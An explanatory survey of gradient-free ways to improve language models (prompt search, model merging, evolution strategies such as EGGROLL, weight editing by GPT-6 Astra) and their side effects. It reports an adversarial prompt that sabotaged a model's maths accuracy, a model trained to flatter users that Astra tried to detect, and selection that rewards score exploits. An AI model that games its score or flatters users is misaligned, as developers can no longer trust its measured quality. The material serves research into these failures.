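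Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain another limit by treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. If a model has learnt to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, a prompt of mostly heads makes it expect a coin that favours heads. Training its weights could also prepare it for a coin whose chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, but no prompt of tosses can, because more tosses only narrow its estimate around one value.

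When a search finds no good prompt, it is hard to tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws this distinction between what a method could represent and what a particular search discovers. In one case, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B's endorsements of users' actions match those in human replies. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no instruction better than the original. Perhaps no prompt would have worked, but a different search might have succeeded.

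It can be much easier to find a prompt that harms a model's performance than one that improves it. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for harmful prompts, it found one with a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

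A merge can change each weight only by some combination of the changes already present in its ingredients. It can exaggerate those changes if the mixing coefficients add up to more than 1, and in the Japanese experiment they added up to nearly 2. The models also need the same architecture and usually the same base, although changing the layer order relaxes this requirement. The quality of the ingredients matters more than their size. The merged 13-billion-weight models did worse at Japanese maths than the 7-billion-weight ones because they came from weaker maths models. Adding four irrelevant models to the recipe lowered the score only from 50.0% to 48.4%, but adding eight lowered it to 40.8%.

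Developers can get past this limit by making new models to merge or by continuing the search after merging. Gu and colleagues merged the results of their short gradient-based runs, using CMA-ES to tune a recipe of 960 numbers and testing about 24 candidates per round. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) merges existing models and then runs ES on all the merged model's weights, so the search can move in directions that none of the original models contained.

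## How fast selection is, and compared with what

A training method can be fast in at least five senses: it may finish sooner, use less total computation, need fewer rollouts, fit in less memory, or take less work to set up. Improving one often doesn't improve the others. The Countdown runs by Qiu and colleagues, with 30 variants per round, used about three million rollouts. Thirty machines could finish each round in roughly a thirtieth of the time one machine would take, but the number of rollouts and the total computation would stay the same. RandOpt, which needs only one parallel round, could spread its 5,000 variants over thousands of machines.

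Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speedup for EGGROLL on large models, measured against a naive version of ES rather than gradient-based training. EGGROLL is faster because it makes better use of graphics processors (GPUs), which naive ES leaves mostly idle.

### How EGGROLL shares work among variants

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from memory. By Sarkar and colleagues' figures, an H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Ordinary inference (running a model without training it) keeps the chip busy by fetching each weight once and applying it to hundreds of texts. Naive ES gives every text its own altered copy of the weights, so it uses each fetched number only once and performs less than one operation per byte. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

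EGGROLL makes the perturbations much smaller to store. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, plain ES draws a separate random number for each of the mn weights. EGGROLL instead draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns, and multiplies them to get the perturbation

E = ABᵀ/√r.

The number r, called the rank, is usually 1. For example, if A = (1, −2) and B = (3, 0.5), the rows of the perturbation are (3, 0.5) and (−6, −1). Dividing by √r keeps the typical size of the entries the same at every rank.

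Storing a rank-r perturbation of an m × n weight matrix takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. An 8,192 × 8,192 layer has 67,108,864 weights, but a rank-1 perturbation of it takes 16,384 numbers, 4,096 times fewer. At two bytes per number, the perturbations for 1,024 variants of this layer would take about 137 gigabytes in plain evolution strategies and 34 megabytes in EGGROLL.

The program never has to build E at all. When a variant's layer receives an input x, its output is

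(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx).

The first term contains only the parent's weights, so the GPU can compute it for all the variants together, as in ordinary inference. The second term differs for each variant but takes very little compute. At rank 1, Bᵀx is a single number, which the program multiplies by A. For the 8,192-wide layer, this adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic.

In a rank-1 perturbation, every row is a multiple of the same row, so each variant can differ from the parent only in a very restricted way. The update to the parent is much less restricted because it averages the perturbations of many variants, each of which can have a different pattern.

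Sarkar and colleagues timed a single layer of this width with up to 1,024 inputs at once. EGGROLL reached 91% of the throughput of pure inference, while naive ES was about a hundred times slower. They generated the random numbers in advance, so the 91% figure excludes that time.

The gain is probably much smaller over ES as people use it on language models. Qiu and colleagues ran each variant on 200 problems, so the GPU could reuse each set of altered weights up to 200 times. By the same calculation, that gives about 190 operations per byte for an 8,192-wide layer, nearly two-thirds of what would keep the chip fully busy. EGGROLL's practical advantage is that a developer can spread the same number of answers over many more variants without losing speed.

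### Elapsed time against reinforcement learning

Sarkar and colleagues also compared EGGROLL with GRPO on the same hardware for the same amount of time. They used RWKV-7, a family of open language models, and tuned the settings of both methods with an automatic search. After eight hours on one GPU, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. GRPO made 915 updates and EGGROLL made 618, but GRPO could generate only 64 answers at a time, while EGGROLL could generate more than a thousand. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K with a seven-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, where it generated 8,192 answers at once and GRPO generated 256.

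These are real gains in elapsed time over a gradient method, but the choice of model favours EGGROLL. RWKV compresses the text so far into a summary of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind most chatbots, stores data about every earlier token, which uses memory that could otherwise hold more variants.

On the transformer Qwen3-4B-Base, there is evidence that EGGROLL matches reinforcement learning in accuracy, but not that it is faster. EGGROLL raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average as reinforcement learning. It scored 8.4 points higher than reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and 8.8 points lower on MinervaMath. The reinforcement-learning scores came from another group's paper, so they can't be used to tell which method would be faster on the same machines.

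Another way to save time is to search over fewer numbers. ESSA, which Korotyshova and colleagues introduced in 2025, begins with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction with gradients. Like EGGROLL's perturbations, the correction is a product of two thin matrices. ESSA then uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and a strength for each one. CMA-ES searches over only the strengths, called singular values, while the directions stay fixed. A rank-8 correction to an 8,192-wide layer contains 131,072 numbers but has only eight singular values.

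According to Sarkar and colleagues, ESSA performed about as well as GRPO on maths problems in significantly less time. ESSA's search uses no gradients, but it depends on earlier gradient-based supervised training and can only strengthen or weaken directions learned in that training.

### What the simpler perturbations cost

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) examines whether EGGROLL's restricted perturbations make the updates noisier and whether they push the parent in the wrong direction on average.

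EGGROLL adds very little noise in large models. If the score changes linearly near the parent, the variance of a plain ES update to an m-by-n layer is proportional to mn + 1, and EGGROLL at rank r adds 2(m + n + 1)/r to that. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer at rank 1, the increase is 0.098%. The increase is larger, and so easier to measure, in small matrices. Kaya and Hashemi perturbed 16-by-16 blocks of a small Qwen model, for which their formula gives an increase of 25.7%. They measured 26.4% in the attention block.

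The average direction is exactly right if the score is a quadratic function of the weights, as in the curved landscape that Dailey and colleagues used to explain the evolution strategies paradox. For other functions it has a bias that is, to a first approximation, proportional to σ²/r. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function of four weights for which this bias makes rank-1 EGGROLL move away from the best point when it is near that point, while rank-2 EGGROLL moves towards it.

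They found no sign of this problem in language models. On Countdown and GSM8K, rank 8 gave no reliable improvement over rank 1 and made each round 12% to 25% slower. The size of the perturbations (σ) mattered far more. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

Kaya and Hashemi also propose a faster version, LOO-ROLL. EGGROLL's published code scores every perturbation together with its mirror image, which takes two evaluations. LOO-ROLL scores it once and compares the result with the average score of the other variants. They tested the change in three ways: with the same number of updates, with the same number of evaluations (using twice as many different perturbations per update), and with the same elapsed time. The table shows how far LOO-ROLL was ahead of EGGROLL in some of these tests, in percentage points:

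| Model and task | Same updates | Same evaluations | Same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | +5.4 | −4.8 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Countdown | −3.9 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +0.9 | −1.1 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | +0.4 | −0.1 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

With the same number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL roughly halved the error in each update, but accuracy hardly changed. Dailey and colleagues found something similar on Sudoku, where reducing the noise further stopped helping once there were about 30 variants. LOO-ROLL's large gains came from fitting more updates into the same time. On MATH-500 with the largest model, it made about 523 updates in 29 hours, while EGGROLL made 200. EGGROLL might therefore have closed some of the gap by using fewer perturbations per round.

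### Total computation

ES needs far more computation than gradient descent to train a model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues built a language model with about five million 8-bit integer weights and trained it with up to 1,048,576 variants per round. With the largest population, its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by plain gradient descent on equally large batches of text. But the ES run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

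The result suggests that ES can use extra computation to learn better when data is scarce. But the comparison has weaknesses. The two models had different architectures, and developers rarely train transformers with plain gradient descent because optimisers such as Adam usually work much better.

*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) argues that perturbing the weights is the main source of inefficiency. Its method instead perturbs activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each token. In an 8,192-wide layer, it perturbs 8,192 outputs instead of 67 million weights. Because the layer's inputs are known, an estimate of how its outputs should change can be converted directly into a change to its weights. Each token also gets its own perturbation, so one pass over a 1,000-token text tests 1,000 perturbations.

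Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a transformer version of EGGROLL for pretraining on a million tokens or more. This figure is extrapolated, so it is a rough guide at best. Dust needs large populations and substantially more computation than backpropagation to come close to its performance or, in several settings, beat it. Populations were more effective with larger models. A model with 243 million weights outperformed one 120 times smaller at most population sizes.

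Dust's advantage may not carry over to fine-tuning. In pretraining, every prediction can be scored against the next token in the text, whereas an answer to a maths problem usually gets a single score at the end. With only that score, using a separate perturbation at every token would again make it hard to tell which of the many random draws led to the reward. Fine-tuning also needs far smaller populations, so there is less waste to remove.

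In fine-tuning, the amount of computation ES needs is much closer to that of gradient methods. ES uses less computation per answer because it has no backward pass, but this does not guarantee a better model for the same total computation. Ba and colleagues found that, at equal computation, ES outperformed GRPO only when the models had many tries at each problem.

### Rollouts

The September 2025 abstract of the paper by Qiu and colleagues listed sample efficiency among the advantages of ES over reinforcement learning. The February 2026 version omits sample efficiency but still lists tolerance of delayed rewards, robustness across models, less reward hacking and more stable training.

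The more cautious wording fits the later evidence, since GRPO did better in most of the comparisons by Abdi and colleagues. There is stronger evidence that searching over prompts saves rollouts, because GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average.

Gu and colleagues consider searching all the weights a poor use of rollouts, so their method, HYPER-ES, uses gradients to find directions in weight space. It divides the training problems into up to ten groups and runs GRPO on each group for seven steps, with 256 problems per step. None of these runs needs to produce a good model. CMA-ES then searches for the best way to combine their results.

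With ten groups, the gradient stage uses 17,920 problems, compared with about 20,000 for the full GRPO run. This is the basis for the paper's figure of 10% fewer gradient updates, and the resulting models scored up to about 1% higher. But the search also scores each candidate on 600 problems, so a round of 24 candidates generates 14,400 answers. HYPER-ES therefore replaces a small amount of gradient training with many rollouts, which saves money only if rollouts are much cheaper. The results show that a few gradient steps can find directions worth searching, but they don't show that searching all the weights fails.

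A model that adapts while people are using it has to get more out of each rollout, because it must learn from the questions that arrive, usually without correct answers to check against. ESRL, the hybrid of majority voting and gradient updates from *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, is designed for this setting. In one version, 16 perturbed copies of the model each answer a block of ten questions, and ESRL makes new copies from the updated model for the next block. It skips questions on which the copies nearly all agree or on which no answer appears twice.

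The paper also applied plain ES to the same questions. These are the average accuracies on nine benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, in per cent:

| Model | Unchanged | Plain ES | ESRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.1 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 52.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.1 | 30.8 | 38.3 |

In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, plain ES helped one model slightly and made the other three slightly worse. The perturbed copies were useful as a source of varied answers, but the learning came from gradient updates. The copies also had to stay close to the current model. When ESRL renewed them only every 50 questions, the smallest model's average fell from 37.0% to 33.0%. This single test, with one kind of reward, doesn't rule out a version of ES that adapts quickly, but it doesn't support the idea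 that plain ES already does.

### Memory and engineering effort

The clearest advantage of ES over gradient methods is that it needs less memory. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training all the weights with Adam also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight. At the same precision, that brings the total to about 112 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results that backpropagation must store. Kaya and Hashemi used ES to train a model of this size on GSM8K with a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

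Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-weight RWKV model on 32 GPUs, raising its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 7% to 33% in 12 hours. They could not feasibly run GRPO for comparison because Adam needs too much memory. Gu and colleagues cite a tenfold saving in GPU memory for ES, but the saving depends on the baseline. LoRA needs gradients and running averages only for its small correction, so it saves much of the same memory while still using gradients.

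ES also needs little communication between machines, because machines that share seeds exchange only scores. For very large populations, Sarkar and colleagues reduced the result for each mirrored pair to "better", "worse" or "equal" and packed five results into one byte. The results for a million variants then take about 105 kilobytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a full gradient of a seven-billion-weight model. This difference matters most when the connections between machines are slow.

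The evidence on engineering effort is less clear. Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, unlike ES, made little progress on Countdown unless they tuned its settings for each model. But ES can also fail with poor settings, since its reward collapsed at larger values of σ.

A developer can change the goal just by changing the score. When Sarkar and colleagues trained one model to give at least one correct answer in four attempts, its answers became more varied, whereas training for a single correct answer made them less varied. Implementing LOO-ROLL took changes to only 37 lines of EGGROLL's code. But running EGGROLL efficiently on large transformers required custom software to apply each update to weights split across several GPUs. ESSA and HYPER-ES require gradient-based training as well as a search, so developers who use either must maintain two systems.

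## How far the change stays on target

A developer can give ES a new goal just by changing the score. But even a score that measures exactly the behaviour the developer wants doesn't guarantee that training will leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. ES uses scores only to compare variants on the training prompts, so a change that makes no difference on those prompts doesn't affect the comparison.

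In the earlier example with two weights, only the first weight affected the score, but the update still moved the second by −0.24 by chance. Suppose the second weight affects how well the model writes French. Even if the score measured arithmetic perfectly, the update would still change the model's French, for better or worse. This is off-task drift, and researchers call it forgetting when the model loses abilities it had before.

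### Four tasks in a row

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) measures drift in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion weights. The researchers trained it on four tasks, one after another: Countdown, maths problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 200 training problems. ES ran for 100 rounds per task, with 30 variants in each round. GRPO took about 80 gradient steps per task, without the usual KL penalty.

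The researchers also trained the model on each task separately, and the two methods reached similar accuracy (in per cent):

| Task | Unchanged | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Maths | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

In 100 rounds, ES generated 600,000 answers per task, compared with about 40,000 for GRPO. The researchers estimate that those 100 rounds took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and that 300 rounds took 11 times as much.

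ES changed the weights far more than GRPO did. After the first of the four tasks, the ES model was 87.3 from its starting weights and the GRPO model was 1.0 (the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes). After the fourth task, the distances were 173.0 for ES and 1.84 for GRPO. GRPO left about 88% of the weights within 0.00001 of their original values, while ES left only 2% to 4% that close.

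The researchers measured the KL divergence on all four tasks before and after each stage of training to see how much the model's behaviour had changed. They divided the average drift on the three other tasks by the drift on the task in training, so a ratio of 0 would mean that behaviour changed only on the trained task. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO. But each method had only three runs, and the ES ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

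The contrast is clearer at the maths stage. In the median run, training on maths with ES changed the model's chemistry answers by 0.31 nats and its maths answers by only 0.08, while GRPO changed the answers on each of the four tasks by about 0.01 nats. This is partly because GRPO learned less at this stage, raising maths accuracy by 2.5 points compared with 6.5 for ES. GRPO's changes also went off target in one run, where training on chemistry changed the BoolQ answers by 4.4 nats, about a hundred times the median.

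Drift can also help. The model's chemistry accuracy rose by about five points while ES was training it on maths, before the training included any chemistry problems.

The researchers also used two tests unrelated to the training. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. With ES, the MMLU score fell after every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8%, a loss of 3.7 points, or more than 500 questions. With GRPO, it ended 0.8 points higher than it started. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, but these changes amount to only about 12 and 7 prompts, so they may be chance.

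### A random walk through the weights

The noise in a single update is enough to predict how far ES moves the weights over a whole run. In each round, a weight that has no effect on the score typically moves by α/√N. The changes in different rounds are independent, so their variances add up, and after T rounds the weight has typically moved α√(T/N). Over d such weights, the squared movements also add up, which gives a total distance of about

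√(α²Td/N).

With α = 0.00075, T = 100 rounds, d = 4.02 billion and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. The formula gives 122.8 for 200 rounds (measured 122.8), 150.4 for 300 (measured 150.0) and 173.7 for 400 (measured 173.0).

The formula assumes that no weight affects the score. ES would therefore have moved the model almost exactly as far if the scores had been meaningless. Some of the movement was useful, since accuracy on Countdown more than tripled, but that part is too small to noticeably change the total distance.

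Reducing the drift without giving up progress takes more computation. In the linear approximation used earlier for a single update, each round moves the parent by α in the useful direction, so T rounds of N variants make αT of progress while the drift grows in proportion to α√(T/N). For a fixed amount of progress, the drift is proportional to 1/√(NT), where NT is the total number of variants scored. Halving the drift would therefore take four times as many variants, whether the developer uses larger populations or more rounds with smaller steps.

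Moving the weights a long distance does not necessarily do much harm, because many directions hardly affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers blended the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions, accuracy did not collapse at any proportion. They also moved the model progressively further along each method's overall direction of change. Scores on MMLU and IFEval fell about as much along the ES direction as along random directions. Over the same distance, they fell more along the GRPO direction, although GRPO moves the model much less far in practice.

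Ba and colleagues tested how much of the weight change matters for the trained task. Their ES models were 41 to 44 times as far from the starting weights as their GRPO models. They then undid every change smaller than 0.0015, which restored 78% to 93% of the changed weights to their original values. Accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. They conclude that a small set of larger changes produces the gains.

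In the seven-billion-weight model, keeping only the largest 7% of the changes left the model 61% as far from its starting point as keeping all of them. Purely random movement would give about 59%, so the sizes of the changes are not in themselves a sign that ES had found a few important weights.

### The dispute over forgetting

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported that ES causes catastrophic forgetting. In August, Ba and colleagues found that it need not. Their experiments differed in almost every respect, and the four-task experiment falls between them:

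| | Abdi and colleagues | Ba and colleagues | *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 1.5 billion weights | Four, with 1.5 to 7 billion | Two, with 3 and 4 billion |
| Training | 200 Countdown problems | GSM8K twice, or the maths set DeepScaleR once | 200 problems from each of four tasks in turn |
| Length of training | About 500 rounds | One or two passes through the data | 100 or 300 rounds per task |
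| Other abilities tested | HellaSwag | Four or five untrained tasks | Earlier tasks, MMLU and IFEval |
| Result for ES | A drop of about 10% | Little change on average | Some loss at 100 rounds, more at 300 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. In the experiment by Abdi and colleagues, Countdown accuracy came close to its peak after about 200 rounds. As training continued, Countdown accuracy hardly improved, but the HellaSwag score kept falling. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level.

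Ba and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting, since it came from a small training set, one model and one test of other abilities. Overfitting explains the result only partly, because a model that overfits usually gets worse at new problems of the kind it trained on. Here, Countdown accuracy levelled off while a different ability declined. Random drift would produce this pattern because it continues after the score stops improving. By round 500, drift would have moved the model about 1.6 times as far from its starting point as it had by round 200.

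Ba and colleagues' own results show that a long distance need not mean broad forgetting. They trained three of their models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. When each model gave one answer per question, its average accuracy on those tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points with ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 with GRPO. The model that lost 0.5 points is weak evidence for or against forgetting, because ES did not improve its GSM8K accuracy, which went from 91.8% to 91.0%. The Llama model is a better test because it gained 3.9 points on GSM8K with ES, and it also improved on the other tasks.

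The four-task experiment suggests that training length matters a great deal. With 300 rounds per task, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply as training went on, so the main comparison used 100. Even then, average Countdown accuracy over three ES runs fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% at the end, with large differences between runs. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

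Forgetting under ES therefore seems to be a risk that depends on the settings. It is worst when training continues after the score has levelled off, or when a developer trains one model on several tasks in succession. The training score doesn't reveal forgetting, so the developer has to test the model's other abilities during the run and stop when those abilities decline.

### A wider range of answers

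GRPO also has a side effect. It makes a model's answers less varied, which shows up when the model gets many tries at each problem. For the equal-computation runs by Ba and colleagues, the table shows the change in the average share of problems solved relative to the original model, in percentage points, with one answer per problem and with 32. The first three rows cover six tasks after training on GSM8K, and the last covers four maths benchmarks after training on DeepScaleR.

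| Model | GRPO, 1 answer | ES, 1 answer | GRPO, 32 answers | ES, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.9 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +5.2 | +2.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |

Two of the six tasks are multiple choice, which makes their 32-answer scores hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, a model that guessed at random 32 times would almost always pick the right option at least once. A higher score may only mean that the guesses were more varied. But without those two tasks, ES is still one to three points ahead of GRPO at 32 answers in each of the first three rows.

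Hayes and colleagues tested whether ES had kept the range of answers wide only by changing the model very little. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three maths benchmarks, they compared their ES model with a published reinforcement-learning model. The ES model solved 84 problems that the original model had got wrong and failed 24 that the original had got right. For the reinforcement-learning model, the figures were 52 and 106. In this comparison, then, ES did teach the model something, although the two models came from different groups and training set-ups.

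The ES model's wrong answers were also more varied than the reinforcement-learning model's. On more than a quarter of the problems that the reinforcement-learning model had lost, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so sampling more answers would hardly help. This difference matters even when no one can check which answer is right, because the answers can still be put to a vote. As Hayes and colleagues included more answers in the vote, ES overtook reinforcement learning. On two of the three benchmarks, voting with the reinforcement-learning model did worse than voting with the original model.

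Which side effect matters more depends on how the model is used. A model that searches for proofs can try many answers and check them, so it benefits from the variety that ES preserves. A general assistant usually answers once and has to keep all its other abilities, so GRPO's smaller drift is more valuable.

### Editing weights on purpose

ES makes random changes to all the weights and uses their scores to favour the better ones. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the changes by reasoning about what the weights do. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradients or a training loop. Astra could inspect the weights with Python code and test Qwen up to 50 times.

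Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines instead of finishing its reasoning. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra reduced the repetition:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version that went round in circles.
2. It ran the texts through the model and recorded the activations at one layer, which are 1,024 numbers for each token.
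3. It subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the repetitive ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u, in which the activations shift when the model is looping.
4. It then edited part of the weights in two layers. These weights form columns of 1,024 numbers, and each column adds some multiple of itself to the activations. Astra changed 64 columns in each layer.

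Each chosen column w became

w − 6(u·w)u,

where u·w measures how strongly the column pushes the activations towards looping. Subtracting (u·w)u once would remove the push. Subtracting it six times reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. The edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results, in per cent:

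| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The improvement depended on the direction of the edit. On practice problems, the model scored about 9% before editing, 12.5% after an edit in a random direction, and 55% after the final edit.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how narrow the change in behaviour is. Astra trained on maths problems and edited 0.016% of the weights, but the IFEval score tripled as well, rising 41 points, because looping had also spoiled the model's answers there. In the four-task experiment, ES changed nearly every weight of a different, larger model, and its IFEval score moved by only 2.2 points.

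The edit removed an obstacle, the model's looping, and did not add mathematical ability. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points to a test on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, where Astra raised the maths score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. He also notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of tests, and that the results were erratic. With 25 tests instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%. The team also did not compare the edit with simpler remedies, such as different sampling settings.

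In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) add that Astra's instructions had mentioned looping as a possible problem. They show that the edit is a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. In their view, Astra acted like a clever researcher using known methods. But its short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than samples of the model's own looping.

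Astra also relied on selection. After finding the direction in 15 minutes, it spent about eight hours trying different columns and strengths and comparing their scores. Barry replaced this search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers under given constraints. He built both kinds of precision into the constraints by requiring the edit to push the activations away from u on looping tokens and leave them almost unchanged on productive ones. The solution changed only 16,291 weights. In Barry's tests, it scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit, and was slightly better on GSM8K and slightly worse on IFEval.

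Barry could write those constraints because he already knew what looping looked like and could label examples of it. Many faults are harder to find. In another experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to pick out a model trained to flatter its users. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see which words the models attended to in texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by luck one time in eight.

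## How the selection criterion determines what is optimised

Astra had to work out what some of the weights did before it could edit them usefully. With selection, a developer can improve a model without understanding its weights, but only in ways that the score measures. If the developer wants clear explanations but scores answers by length, selection produces long answers.

The general argument has three steps:

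1. The score alone decides which variants survive, or how much each one counts in an update. Two variants with the same score are interchangeable, however differently they behave.
2. Selection therefore raises every trait that tends to be higher in high-scoring variants, whether or not anyone wanted it. A trait here is anything measurable about a variant, such as its accuracy, its politeness or the length of its answers.
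3. The developer's goal is just one of these traits. Selection improves it only as far as differences in the goal explain differences in the score.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a formula for how much selection changes a trait in one generation:

R = h²S.

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² (heritability) is the share of that lead they are expected to pass on, and R is the resulting change in the offspring. If a farmer breeds only from chickens weighing 500 grams more than the flock average, and the heritability of weight is 0.4, the offspring will average about 200 grams more than the flock did.

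Copying a model preserves its weights exactly, so nothing is lost at that step. Selection is less effective when the score measures the goal imperfectly. If the score is the goal plus an unrelated error, the share of the score's variance that comes from the goal corresponds to heritability in breeding.

Selection also changes traits that nobody measured, which breeders call a correlated response. If heavier chickens tend to inherit weaker legs, the next generation will have weaker legs even if the farmer never examines one. When a developer keeps the best of many variants, the expected change in any trait is

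i × r × s,

where i is the winner's lead over the average score in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the trait and the score among the variants, and s is the trait's own standard deviation. The formula assumes that the trait changes with the score along a straight line, on average. The best of 1,000 variants leads by about 3.24 standard deviations. If answer length has a correlation of 0.5 with the score and a standard deviation of 20 words, the winner's answers will be about 32 words longer than average.

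A similar formula holds for ES. If a trait changes linearly with the weights, one update changes it by (α/σ) × r × s. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used, α/σ is 0.5, so answers would grow by about five words per round for as long as the correlation lasted. Here r is the correlation between the trait and the score among the 30 variants drawn, so it is partly due to chance. A trait unrelated to the score will typically still show a correlation of about 0.19 in one direction or the other, and the resulting change in the trait is off-task drift.

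The effect of selection depends on how the variants differ as well as on how they are scored. If all the variants are equally polite, selection cannot make the model more polite, even if politeness makes up most of the score. Likewise, selection cannot favour a way of cheating the score until some variant happens to use it.

### When part of the score is an exploit

Suppose a variant's score is its quality plus an exploit, meaning anything that raises the score without raising quality, such as a confident tone that impresses the grader. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if the two are independent and normally distributed, the winner's lead divides between them in proportion to their variances.

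If the exploit also has a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard deviation is √2, and the best of 1,000 variants beats the average by about 4.6 points, split equally between quality and the exploit. If the exploit has a standard deviation of 3, the score's standard deviation is √10, and the best variant beats the average by about 10.2 points. Quality contributes a tenth of the variance, so it rises by about 1.0 while the exploit rises by about 9.2. Choosing the best of four variants by a score that measured quality alone would raise quality by about the same amount.

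The same arithmetic applies when the error is luck in the scoring, but a gain from luck disappears when the developer tests the winner again. An exploit is part of the variant, so it raises the score on new questions too, and the next round's variants inherit it.

In this example, selection always improves quality at least a little, but quality can fall if it is negatively correlated with the exploit. With the larger exploit and a correlation of −0.5, choosing the best of 1,000 would lower quality by about 0.6 and raise the exploit by about 9.2. With this exploit, any correlation below −1/3 would make quality fall.

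### Rare, very large errors

Scores can include extreme values that a normal distribution would hardly ever produce. Suppose that one variant in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 100 points to its score, and that variants otherwise differ only in quality, with a standard deviation of 1. Among 100 variants, usually none exploits the bug, and the winner's quality averages about 2.3. Among 1,000 variants, the chance that at least one exploits it is 63%, and the winner's average quality drops to about 1.4. Among 3,000, it is about 0.9. Testing more variants lowers the winner's quality here because a variant that exploits the bug beats all those that don't, whatever its quality.

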